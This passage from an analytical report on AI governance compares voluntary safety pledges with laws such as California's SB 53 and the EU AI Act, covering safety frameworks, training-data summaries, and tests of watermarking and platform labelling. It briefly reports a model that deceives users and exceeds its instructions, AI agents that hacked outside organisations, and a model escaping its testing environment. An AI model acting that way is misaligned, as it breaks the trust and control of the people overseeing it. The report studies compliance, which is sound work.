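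Jain's explanation suggests that the decision followed internal policy. OpenAI also had a commercial reason, because businesses don't want to give their systems to a model that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. By then, California law also required OpenAI to comply with its published framework. The decision was good follow-through on the Seoul commitments whatever the motive, but it is weak evidence that the commitments caused it. A better test would be how a developer handles a model that sells well, works reliably for customers and still crosses a threshold.

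### When the law required a framework

California was the first US state to make safety frameworks compulsory. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, but on 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) lists the law's main duties, which include publishing safety frameworks and transparency reports, sharing assessments of catastrophic risk, and reporting critical safety incidents.

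California's AI safety law requires large frontier developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, to write a safety framework, publish it and comply with it. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that there are five to eight such developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, although it is unclear what counts as one.

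SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it defines the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but that clause doesn't specify where to set them. *SB 53 (Wiener)*, a 2025 analysis for the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, called the bill's approach "very light-touch". CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds the same pattern across US states, where the strictest proposals failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law.

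This gives defenders of voluntary commitments a better argument than the White House scheme did. By the time legislators drafted SB 53, a dozen companies had published frameworks, so requiring one looked practical. The Seoul pledge may have made the law easier to pass by persuading companies such as Meta and Amazon to write frameworks. It may also have led legislators to settle for what companies had already accepted.

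SB 53 copied existing practice, so few companies still had to adopt it. METR's comparison listed twelve published frameworks in March 2025 and still twelve in December, three months after Newsom signed the bill. All five companies that Brookings names had published frameworks before it became law. The Seoul signatories without frameworks, such as Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, are mostly smaller or based abroad, and the law probably doesn't require them to publish one.

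SB 53 led to a second set of documents. In December 2025, weeks before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary policy. According to TensorFeed, a technology news site, OpenAI did the same in May 2026, adding a Frontier Governance Framework alongside its Preparedness Framework.

SB 53 got Anthropic to plan for much smaller disasters than its voluntary policy was about. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Anthropic's new compliance framework uses nearly the same figures, while its voluntary policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for more extreme dangers, such as threats to human existence. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, written before SB 53, defines severe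 harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Having two documents also lets a company keep its more ambitious promises in its voluntary policy, where breaking them is less likely to bring a penalty. It can revise that policy whenever it likes and put only what the law demands in the compliance framework. The law firm ZwillGen expected SB 53 to make large developers combine their policies into one framework, but Anthropic and OpenAI have more or less done the opposite, with separate voluntary and compliance documents.

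Developers may also need more time to write a compliance policy than the law gives them. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey, OpenAI said it had no written requirement to notify any external body of serious incidents. By then, SB 53 had been in effect for several months, and it required developers to report critical incidents within 15 days. OpenAI may have been describing only its voluntary policies, and it may report incidents without a written rule. Anthropic's compliance framework, by contrast, sets out who investigates an incident and when the company must tell the authorities.

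Other companies rewrote their frameworks in the spring. Meta published a longer version on 7 April 2026, with new material on losing control of AI systems, and Google DeepMind updated its framework ten days later. The Future of Life Institute links the fuller frameworks to approaching deadlines in the United States and the EU. Both updates came after SB 53 took effect and about four months before the AI Office could begin enforcing the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, so European enforcement fits the timing better. But companies were also releasing new models quickly, and a company may revise its framework because it has a new model to assess.

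New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. Both have a threshold clause like California's, so a company that complies with SB 53 already has most of what it needs to meet that clause. New York is stricter about incidents, which developers must report within 72 hours. Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

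The audits should make it easier to separate the law's effect from the pledge's. The Seoul signatories promised to explain how outsiders would be involved in checking their frameworks, but they didn't promise independent audits. Only two of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues scored committed to regular outside reviews of compliance. G42 promised an annual audit, and Anthropic promised a roughly annual review limited to whether it had followed its procedures. If OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta introduce audits as 2028 approaches, the Illinois law will be a much better explanation than their 2024 pledges.

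## Training-data summaries before and after fines became possible

From August 2025 to August 2026, developers who released a new general-purpose AI (GPAI) model in the EU had to publish a summary of its training data, but regulators could not yet enforce this requirement. Most of the large developers had just signed the EU Code of Practice.

The year before fines became possible in August 2026 is the closest thing to a natural experiment on early compliance in AI. A company should have published training-data summaries with its new models if the law alone or signing the Code was enough to change its behavior, and around August 2026 if it was waiting until it could be fined.

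### What the signatories agreed to

The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter gives companies a form for documenting their models. The copyright chapter covers the policy they need for complying with EU copyright law. Signatories promise, for example, that their web crawlers (programs that collect pages from the internet) will respect robots.txt, a file website owners use to turn crawlers away. The safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies whose models are advanced enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risks.

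Meta refused to sign because it thought the Code would hold back innovation, and accused Europe of taking "the wrong path on AI", Euronews reported. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets its transparency and copyright duties.

The list of signatories started at 26. One version of the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 28 full signatories, and a later version lists 21. Between the two versions, eight small organisations, including Lawise and Humane Technology, left the list, one joined, and every large developer stayed. The Commission gives no reason for the departures. Some of the eight may never have provided a general-purpose AI model.

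Signing has practical advantages. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on signing the Code, companies that don't sign have to explain how their own measures satisfy the Act, and may face more requests for information and access to their models. The AI Office had also promised to be lenient with signatories at first, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) describes the whole year before enforcement as a grace period for working with the office.

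Article 53(1)(d) of the Act requires every GPAI provider to publish a training-data summary, whether or not it signed the Code. The European Commission's *General FAQ* on the summaries describes them as mandatory and the Code as a voluntary scheme that addresses other obligations. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), from the digital-policy think tank Open Future, argues that signatories had also committed to the summary through the Code. The Commission's reading seems more accurate, so a signatory that published no summary may have broken the law without breaking its pledge. The summaries can therefore show only whether signatories also met a closely related duty before anyone could fine them.

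### What goes into a summary

The Commission published a compulsory template for the summaries on 24 July 2025, nine days before the duty began to apply. Providers must list the large public datasets they used and describe their private ones. They must also name their crawlers, say when the crawlers collected data, and list the top 10 percent of the domains they took content from (small companies can list fewer). The template also requires them to say whether they trained on data from their own users and what they did to remove illegal content.

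The summary is due by the day the model goes on the EU market, and it has to be easy to find on the company's website. For models on the market before 2 August 2025, companies have until 2 August 2027.

A company could fully comply with the summary template and still tell copyright holders less than they need. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the template for accepting broad ranges instead of precise figures. The template's top category for text is "more than 10 trillion" tokens, the small chunks of text that language models process. Maynard points out in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that this category includes both Google's Gemini 3 Pro and SmolLM3, a small open model with 3 billion parameters.

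The list of domains is more revealing, and probably riskier to publish. Several AI companies are fighting lawsuits over their training data, and a website owner who finds their domain on the list has evidence for another lawsuit. Publishing the summary is therefore a better sign of a company's willingness to comply than a general statement of principles.

### The first five summaries

The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin was the first to look for the summaries systematically, in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). The researchers used search engines and AI search tools, then checked model repositories, company legal pages and technical reports by hand. They began with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries from any of the six. They then used an index of open-source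 models to look for other developers.

The researchers found five summaries. The paper's abstract dates the count to 12 January 2026, while the body gives 20 January. Four of the summaries were clearly labelled. The fifth was a file that Microsoft placed alongside its Phi-4 model. It resembled the template, but the researchers weren't sure Microsoft meant it as a legal summary.

| Developer and model | Signed the Code? | Transparency | Usefulness |
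|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus | No | A | A+ |
| Bria AI, Bria 3.2 | Yes | B+ | A |
| Hugging Face, SmolLM3 | No | B+ | B+ |
| SpeakLeash, Bielik v3 | No | B+ | C+ |
| Microsoft, Phi-4 | Yes | D | F |

The transparency grade measures how fully and clearly a company gave the required information. The usefulness grade measures whether people such as copyright holders could find the information, understand it and act on it. To produce the grades, the researchers answered up to 242 questions about each summary, such as whether it included contact details. An adequate answer earned full marks, and a partial answer earned half. The researchers weighted the questions from 1 to 25 by how important they judged each one to be (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, *Methodology*, 2026).

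The researchers counted the template's optional fields as compulsory, so a company could lose marks for giving only what the Act requires. The check on the scoring was also fairly weak. A second researcher reviewed the first one's scores instead of scoring independently, and the two recorded no disagreement.

But whole sections were missing from Microsoft's file, so its low grades don't depend on fine judgements. When asked whether it had trained on public data, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information".

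Blankvoort and colleagues argue in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) that if small teams can publish a good summary, well-funded AI companies can too. This is only partly convincing. Bria AI trains only on licensed data, which requires little disclosure, and according to Maynard, the Swiss, Polish and Hugging Face teams reported no crawling of their own. OpenAI and Google have many more sources to describe and more to fear from copyright holders. But they also have far more lawyers, and they could have published an incomplete summary while they worked on a better one.

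### When the large developers published

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, five days after the duty began. Google released Gemini 3 in November, and Mistral released its 3-series models in early December. Open Future found that each company had published only a short passage about training data, and that OpenAI's and Google's passages were much like those for their earlier models.

Google and OpenAI told the news site Euractiv in January that they were trying to understand the requirements, according to Blankvoort and colleagues. Mistral didn't respond. Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that the Commission was by then questioning whether leading firms complied. In late March, the ADAPT Centre's *New Findings from a Mozilla-funded project at the AI Accountability Lab* (2026) still counted only four providers with summaries, all offering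 small or open-source models.

Nobody keeps an official register of the summaries, so the best available dates are when outsiders first reported them. Maynard, who collects the summaries independently, counted eleven models with summaries, from seven providers, in June or July 2026. The AI Accountability Lab published its next count on 7 August. Together with the lab's earlier searches, these counts narrow down when each large developer first published a summary.

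| Developer | Signed the Code? | Last reported without a summary | First reported with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | No earlier report | January 2026 (unlabelled file) |
| OpenAI | Yes | 4 March 2026 | June or July 2026 |
| Google | Yes | 4 March 2026 | June or July 2026 |
| Meta | No | January 2026 | June or July 2026 |
| Anthropic | Yes | June or July 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
| Mistral AI | Yes | June or July 2026 | 7 August 2026 |
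| xAI | Safety chapter only | June or July 2026 | 7 August 2026 |

Some companies may have published earlier than the table shows. Maynard's count left out Bria AI, whose summary Blankvoort and colleagues had already found, so the count may have missed others.

Maynard thinks most of the companies without summaries were relying on the 2027 deadline for older models. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of his own examples, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, came out in June 2026, too late to qualify. Mistral's 3-series models were also too new.

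Open Future offers two better explanations. One is that companies were buying time, each hoping a competitor would publish a full summary first. The other is that they were reluctant to admit how similar their data was, since they probably all train on whatever public material they can get. The approach of enforcement can explain why they published when they did, but the second reason can't, because it would have applied just as much in August 2026 as in January.

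OpenAI's other publications fit the same pattern. *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, as enforcement approached, the company outlined how its safety, security and transparency work follows the Code. The article appeared on 31 July, two days before enforcement began and more than a year after the Commission published the Code.

### Measuring the rush before the deadline

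On 7 August 2026, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported 39 summaries. The five found in January make up 13 percent of that total, although 46 percent of the time between the start of the duty and the August count had passed by 20 January. If companies had published at an even pace, the researchers would have found about 18 by then.

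Economists call this kind of clustering around a threshold "bunching." The 13 percent is only a rough measure of it, partly because a summary isn't due until its model goes on the market. If companies released more models in the spring than in the autumn, the number of summaries would have risen even if every company had published on time.

The later deadline for older models also affects the figure, because at most three of the five summaries were due in January. Phi-4 and SmolLM3 were on the market before August 2025, so Microsoft and Hugging Face had until 2027 to publish their summaries.

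The researchers may also have become better at finding the summaries. In August the lab complained that they were very difficult to find, and that it had found Google's, Anthropic's and Mistral's pages almost by accident. Some of the 39 might already have been online in January without anyone noticing.

A better measure would be how late each summary was. Companies have to enter the date they put the model on the market, so researchers would need only the date each summary first appeared. Google, for example, launched Gemini 3 in November 2025 and had no summary in early March, so it was more than three months late. Mistral was at least six months late with Mistral Large 3, unless Maynard overlooked its page. These delays are stronger evidence of waiting than the 13 percent because they don't depend on how many models came out afterwards.

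The template's late arrival could justify a delay of weeks, or perhaps a few months for a company with complicated data, but it is a weak justification for releasing a new model in December 2025 without a summary.

### What the later summaries left out

Most summaries in the August count earned a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. On the lab's scale, a C means a document is "not transparent and useful" and has some major limitations. The lab concluded that most providers were trying to "box-tick their way out" of their obligations.

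Its examples support much of that criticism. No provider had listed the specific websites it crawled, although the template requires the main domains. Most said they had used Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without saying which version, so a website owner couldn't check whether the data included a particular page. Mistral didn't name its crawlers, and website owners need those names to block them. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" certain methods to filter illegal content, so readers can't tell whether it used them.

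If the companies had delayed because they needed time to trace their data, their summaries should have been more detailed. That work would have produced a list of domains, but none of the summaries included one. The lab's findings fit better with companies doing enough to avoid being the obvious target for a fine. However, some companies may have had a more detailed summary ready and left parts out on legal advice.

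Companies were late both in changing their practices and in publishing documents, whereas the decoupling theory predicts that they would publish documents promptly and only change their practices late. The documents may have been late because a training-data summary exposes a company to lawsuits in a way that most policy documents don't.

### Signatories and other companies

The AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries, 64 of which the lab has graded, and 46 models that the lab believes should have a summary but don't. The share of summaries that are missing has hardly changed since August, rising from 34 percent to 37 percent. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 80 summaries include some that aren't due until 2027, for several old Microsoft models.

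All 46 missing models belong to companies that signed the Code, probably because the lab looked for gaps mainly among signatories. In August it named Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Xiaomi among the Chinese companies that had released models without publishing summaries, but none of their models is on the current missing list. The lab's lists are also incomplete for signatories, since GPT-5 isn't on either of them.

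The lists can still show how individual signatories behaved. IBM, ServiceNow, WRITER and Almawave all have models on the missing list, and the lab found no summaries from any of them. Google has 14 models on that list, more than any other company. This may partly reflect a disagreement about what counts as a summary, because Google uses one document for a whole family of models. The Commission allows this only if the summaries would be identical and the document makes clear which models it covers.

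Anthropic seems to have started publishing summaries with later models, such as Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, without going back to add them for earlier ones, up to Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI has published a summary for one version of GPT-5.6, Luna, but the lab found none for the other two, Sol and Terra. If Luna's data also covers them, OpenAI may not need separate summaries, though it would have to say so.

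Meta is the most useful comparison because it is a large developer that refused to sign. The lab has graded three of Meta's summaries and gave each a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Most of Anthropic's summaries got the same grades, while OpenAI and Google did slightly better on transparency, with a C+. Meta's first summary appeared at about the same time as Google's and OpenAI's, and apparently before Anthropic's and Mistral's.

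The best grades went to small, open developers, whether or not they had signed. Pleias, a French signatory, got an A+ on both measures for one summary, and the Swiss AI Initiative, which didn't sign, got an A and an A+ for its first. So a developer's openness seems to predict the quality of its summary much better than its signature does. Signatories' summaries don't look better than other companies', though they should have even if signing had no effect, because companies already inclined to comply are more likely to sign.

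This is evidence against pledging having a large effect on compliance with this duty, but it doesn't mean the Code failed. Most of the signatories' promises involve documents that only the AI Office sees, and they may have kept those promises on time. Companies may also have delayed the summary because it had to be public.

### The first enforcement steps

Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents GPAI providers, says he saw first-hand that the AI Office was cooperative before August 2026. He says its first formal requests for information, on 24 August, showed that it now expected providers to have used the year to prepare. The Commission had told the European Parliament that the office would check whether summaries followed the template. The Commission also said in its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) that the office supervises all providers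 on this point, whether or not they signed the Code.

The office asked more than 30 companies to explain how they were complying with EU copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said these included companies that hadn't published the training-data form and companies that hadn't answered informal questions about copyright. She didn't name them. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral didn't immediately respond when Euractiv asked whether the Commission had contacted them.

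The Commission can't fine a company for ignoring a first request for information. If the company also ignores a second request, the Commission can fine it for that alone. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the Commission was ready to take every step needed to make companies comply. The Commission has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

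Some companies that had not signed the Code published summaries once fines were possible. As of 7 August, the lab had found a summary from only one Chinese developer, MiniMax. Its current list also includes ByteDance, Tencent and DeepSeek, none of which signed the Code. Some of their summaries may be for newly released models, and the lab may have missed others in August. But unlike the Code, the prospect of a fine can explain why these companies published.

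The Commission's other requests that August went to some developers of the most advanced models, after several widely reported security incidents. It asked how they protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor models after public release. Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't sent these requests to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some.

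By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes its testing environment. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been and what they had changed in response, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

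Uuk also describes an open letter from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, who want the Commission to follow up its requests with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines. They argue that the Act's most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify them.

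## Tests of deployed systems and model repositories

Outsiders can test one early promise, to mark AI-generated content, without relying on what companies publish about themselves. Companies made this promise in the White House commitments and could add it to their AI Pact pledges. Article 50 of the AI Act has required such marking since August 2026. A researcher can generate an image, download it and look for the mark.

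### How marks work and how they get lost

A visible label, such as a logo in the corner of an image, shows viewers that AI made the content. Testers can check for it by looking, but anyone can crop it out.

Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the image or video. Many generators follow the metadata standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. C2PA metadata, called content credentials, can record which camera or AI system made a file, when, and whether someone edited it. Free software can detect changes to the credentials by checking a cryptographic signature, though *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that the signature doesn't protect every part of the file.

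Credentials are much easier to remove than to forge. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip them. So a file without credentials may still come from a generator that added them.

A watermark is a pattern hidden in the content, such as changes to an image's pixels that are too slight for people to notice. It can survive processing that removes metadata, but testers usually need the right detector to find it, and some companies keep their detectors private. Tests are therefore better at confirming that a company marks its content than at proving that it doesn't.

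### Fifty image generators

In *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025), Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig tested 50 popular image generators before the law required marking. They chose ten developers that offered their own models, 30 apps and websites from the top results in Google Search and Apple's App Store, and ten popular models or apps on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing AI models.

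The researchers generated at least two images with each system. One prompt asked for a PhD student and the other for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the Trump prompt, they asked for a deepfake of a flood in Maastricht instead. They then read the images' metadata, checked them with C2PA's verification tool and the two public watermark detectors they had found, and looked for visible labels.

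Nineteen of the 50 systems (38 percent) used machine-readable marking, and five of those marked only some of their images. Nine (18 percent) added a visible label, but five of those let users remove it, often by paying. Only four systems (8 percent) always labelled the deepfake, and they put the same label on every other image.

The 38 percent figure could be too low, because the researchers may have missed watermarks whose detectors aren't public. It could also overstate deliberate adoption, because six of the eight systems with watermarks seem to have inherited them from open-source code used with Stability AI's and Black Forest Labs' models. Their providers didn't mention the watermarks and may not have known about them. The researchers also counted marking that a provider's documentation described, so the figure isn't based only on product tests.

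The results Rijsbosch and colleagues give for each system allow a comparison of companies by pledge, though they didn't make one. Adobe, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Stability AI and xAI had all promised marking in the White House or Seoul commitments, and all seven had it in the generators they ran themselves. Only 12 of the other 43 systems (28 percent) had it.

Most of those 43 were apps built on someone else's model, so the ten developers with their own models make a fairer comparison. All five that had made the pledge marked their images, as did three of the five that hadn't (Ideogram, Midjourney and Runway). The difference between the groups is two companies, Craiyon and Leonardo.Ai, which is too few to attribute much effect to the pledge.

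Large developers also have their own reasons to mark images. The researchers suggest that these companies want to keep AI-generated images from polluting their social media platforms and training data. Adobe and Microsoft helped start the projects that C2PA grew out of, so they had an interest in the technology regardless of any pledge they signed.

Of the seven companies that had promised marking, only Adobe added a visible label. Visible labels cost little and are technically easy to add, so the researchers think companies avoid them because customers dislike them. Marking also sometimes depended on where a model was run. Stability AI's own tool marked its images, but two of the company's models produced unmarked images when the researchers ran them through Hugging Face's pages.

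### The code on marking and labelling

The European Commission (2026) published a separate voluntary code for these duties on 10 June 2026, less than eight weeks before they began to apply. Six independent experts drafted the code. One section covers companies that provide AI generators, and the other covers organisations that use them to publish deepfakes or certain texts.

According to the European Commission, an organisation must sign a whole section of the transparency code, so it can't choose only the easy promises, as it can with the AI Pact's optional pledges. Providers agree to combine digitally signed metadata with imperceptible watermarks (Cuatrecasas' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026)) and to offer a detector. Verfassungsblog (2026) adds that they must keep testing their tools against new attacks and forbid users from deliberately removing marks.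 In return, enforcement becomes more predictable for them, as it does for signatories of the Code of Practice for general-purpose models.

About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, and the European Commission (2026) listed 266 by 18 November. Of these, 103 had signed the section for providers and 219 the section for publishers, so 56 had signed both. The total slightly overstates the breadth of uptake, because two advertising networks are listed 14 times between them, once for each local office.

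Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the section for providers, although Meta had refused to sign the general-purpose code a year earlier. Meta's choice suggests that companies judge each pledge by its requirements.

Adobe, Stability AI, Midjourney and xAI are missing from the list, although Adobe and Stability AI had promised marking to the White House in 2023. All four had machine-readable marking in the 2025 test, so a company's absence from the list doesn't mean its images are unmarked.

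### Generators and detectors after August 2026

The new rules also require detection. On 12 August 2026, Indicator, a publication, and WITNESS, a human rights organisation, reported on whether 13 companies, including Google, Meta, Midjourney and TikTok, had detectors and how well they worked. Seven companies appeared to have no public detector. Only one of the existing detectors recognised every image from its own company's generator.

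Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI promised the White House in July 2023 that they would develop tools for identifying content from their own systems, but they didn't say the tools would be public. Google released one relatively early. The EBU (2026), an association of public broadcasters, reports that Meta introduced its detector only around the summer of 2026. Because that was about three years after the pledge and close to a legal deadline, the timing is better evidence that the law influenced Meta than that the pledge did.

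It isn't clear which law had the most effect. California's AI Transparency Act took effect at almost the same time and covered generators with at least a million users. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (California State Senate, 2026) reports that the experts who led the work on the EU code's marking rules say those rules are aligned with California's.

In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) came closest to repeating the 2025 test. On 21 September they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, and checked each file for marks. The table compares their findings with the Commission's November list of signatories.

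| Tool | On the code's list of providers? | Metadata | Watermark found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Gemini | Yes | C2PA credentials | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | C2PA credentials | In the image, not the video |
| Meta AI | Yes | Other metadata | No |
| Runway | No | C2PA credentials | Yes |
| Adobe | No | C2PA credentials | No |
| CapCut | No | C2PA credentials | No |
| Grok (xAI) | No | C2PA credentials | No |
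| HappyHorse | No | Other metadata | No |
| Kling AI | No | Other metadata | No |
| Luma | No | None | No, only a visible one |

Fifteen of the 17 files had machine-readable marks, but that doesn't show that generators had improved. The five tools also in the 2025 test (Adobe, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI and Runway) were already marking images then, and the researchers retested none of the 31 systems that had failed. The law had the most to change among the small apps in that group. The extension for older systems ended on 2 December, so retesting the original 50 systems would now be a good measure of the law's effect.

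Signing the code made little difference to whether a file was marked at all. All five files from signatories had a mark, as did 10 of the 12 from other companies. Signatories more often used both C2PA credentials and a watermark, as the code asks. Three of their five files had both, compared with one of the other 12.

That is weak evidence in the code's favour, because all four of those files carried SynthID, Google's watermark, and the researchers could search only for watermarks with public detectors. Meta has said that it uses an invisible watermark, which this test could easily have missed. Older tools also had until December to comply.

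### When platforms lose or ignore the marks

A mark helps viewers only if the platform where they see the image detects it. In October 2025 Indicator published 516 AI-generated posts on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, five platforms that had promised to label such content. They labelled 169 of the posts (33 percent). Google and Meta regularly failed to label content made with their own generators.

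In March 2026 Indicator repeated its audit with more than 200 images and videos, and every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, at 67 percent, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. David Evan Harris, who helped write California's law, told Indicator the results confirmed that the companies' voluntary commitments "cannot be taken seriously". His criticism fits Instagram's performance at the time, but the other platforms had improved before either law applied, perhaps because they were preparing for the laws or responding to the first audit.

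Incompatible standards caused some of the failures. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee but didn't seem to be adding content credentials to its own AI images. It instead used a metadata standard from IPTC, which reports that LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube failed to recognise some images that Instagram recognised. Meta could therefore keep its promise to mark images even if most viewers never saw a label.

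In their September test, Rijsbosch and colleagues uploaded their files to four platforms, which labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61 percent). Instagram labelled all five files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, the three companies whose tools Indicator had used in March. The sample is very small, but the change from 15 in 105 is too large to be chance. YouTube had introduced a new detection system in May, though The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* notes that the company didn't present it as compliance with the AI Act.

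The platforms also stripped most of the metadata from the files, but the watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's own tools can detect survived. This is a good practical reason to require watermarks as well as metadata.

Labelling was worse on posts that the researchers hadn't made themselves. Among 400 posts they found by searching for topics such as war, elections and disasters, they identified 43 deepfakes, only 14 of which had a platform label. Some creators may have removed the marks, and others may have used tools that never added any. Even if the largest developers have substantively adopted marking, most people who see a deepfake may still get no warning.

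### Mentions of the AI Act on Hugging Face

Image tests cover only a few dozen products. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) looks for traces of the AI Act across all of Hugging Face, where developers share models, datasets and small apps. It draws on 4.2 million repository cards (the pages that describe what a developer has shared), a million discussions, and the titles and messages of 73 million commits (recorded changes to files). The data cover repositories created up to 2 September 2026, a month after fines became possible.

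They searched for the Act's name, its official number and the abbreviation "AIA". Two people then read and sorted the matches by hand, because the abbreviation alone produced about 1,400 false matches, many from projects on Arosi, a language whose standard code is "aia".

Only 1,394 cards, 41 discussions and 132 commits actually referred to the Act. About 81 percent of the cards made a short statement about compliance or responsibility. Some owners claimed to comply, while others told users in the EU that compliance was their own responsibility. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues conclude that these statements focus more on who is responsible for compliance than on how to achieve it. Such a statement takes almost no effort to add, so on its own it is closer to cosmetic adoption.

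There are also signs of more substantial changes. In one discussion, the owners of Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said they had deprecated both models, partly "to get ahead of upcoming compliance requirements" under the Act. This changed what the company offered before the deadline, though it may have wanted to drop these old models anyway.

The 1,394 cards make up 0.033 percent of the 4.2 million repositories, but this share doesn't measure compliance, because the Act places few or no duties on many repositories. A developer of a free, open-source model without systemic risk needs only a copyright policy and a training-data summary, and can publish both without naming the Act. The search also left out text in languages other than English, private and restricted repositories, and code changes whose commit messages didn't link them to the law.

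Reading what a card contains is slower but more informative. A study by Kapitsaki of 11,682 popular dataset cards, cited by Mojica-Hanke and colleagues, found that 3.5 percent described their source data and 6.8 percent had a section on bias and limitations. The Act will require such information for high-risk systems from December 2027, so the study provides a baseline for measuring how developers prepare.

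The Hugging Face search was a single snapshot, so it can't show whether interest in the Act grew as its deadlines approached. But commits have dates, so researchers could use the same data to check whether developers made these changes before August 2025, in the following year, or only once fines were possible.

### What outsiders can't test

Text watermarks show how little a product test can reveal about a company's internal choices. As the model writes, it slightly favours certain suitable words selected using a secret key. Anyone with the key can count how often those words appear and estimate whether the text came from the model. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes how three companies have handled the technique. Google has marked Gemini's text since 2024. OpenAI built a watermark but decided not to release it, partly because people could remove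 it easily. Anthropic announced in August 2026 that it would mark all text from new Claude models.

According to the United Nations University, Anthropic's marking covers models launched on or after 2 August 2026, the day the legal duty began to apply. The White House commitments can't explain the change because they covered only images and sound. Anthropic had also signed the new EU code, but the choice of date suggests that the law prompted the change. The business press reported that some users cancelled their subscriptions in protest.

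Users complained that the watermark would make Claude's writing and code worse, and Anthropic replied that it had no practical effect. Outsiders couldn't settle the argument because Anthropic hadn't yet released matching texts with and without the watermark, or the public detector it had promised. Nemecek and colleagues instead tested the open-source version of Google's method, on which Anthropic's is based, using two models that anyone can download. For ordinary prose, the watermark made no more difference than rerunning the model with a new random seed. For code, it lowered the share of correct answers by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. However, the detector did little better than chance on code. These results support Anthropic's claim about quality in general, but they can't show how strongly Anthropic applies the watermark to Claude.

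Even with a public detector, outside researchers couldn't check every pledge. Anthropic says its watermark can't identify a user. But a company that secretly gave each customer a different key could trace a text by checking which key matched, and no outside test of the text could reveal this. Only an auditor with access to the company's systems could confirm how it assigns keys, or whether it keeps testing its marks against new attacks, as promised in the code. Researchers still depend on audits or the company's word for pledges about work that leaves no trace in the product, such as red-teaming or protecting model weights.

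## What firms did before the GDPR applied

Research on the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, gives a baseline for how early ordinary firms prepare for a new law. If AI developers that signed the AI Pact or the Code of Practice prepare no earlier than those firms did, the pledges probably added little. The research can't measure the effect of a pledge directly, because it doesn't compare firms that promised to comply early with firms that made no promise.

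The EU enacted the GDPR in April 2016, and it applied from 25 May 2018. Firms had two years' notice of that date, which never changed. From that day, regulators could fine a firm up to €20 million or 4 percent of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever was higher.

### What firms said about their readiness

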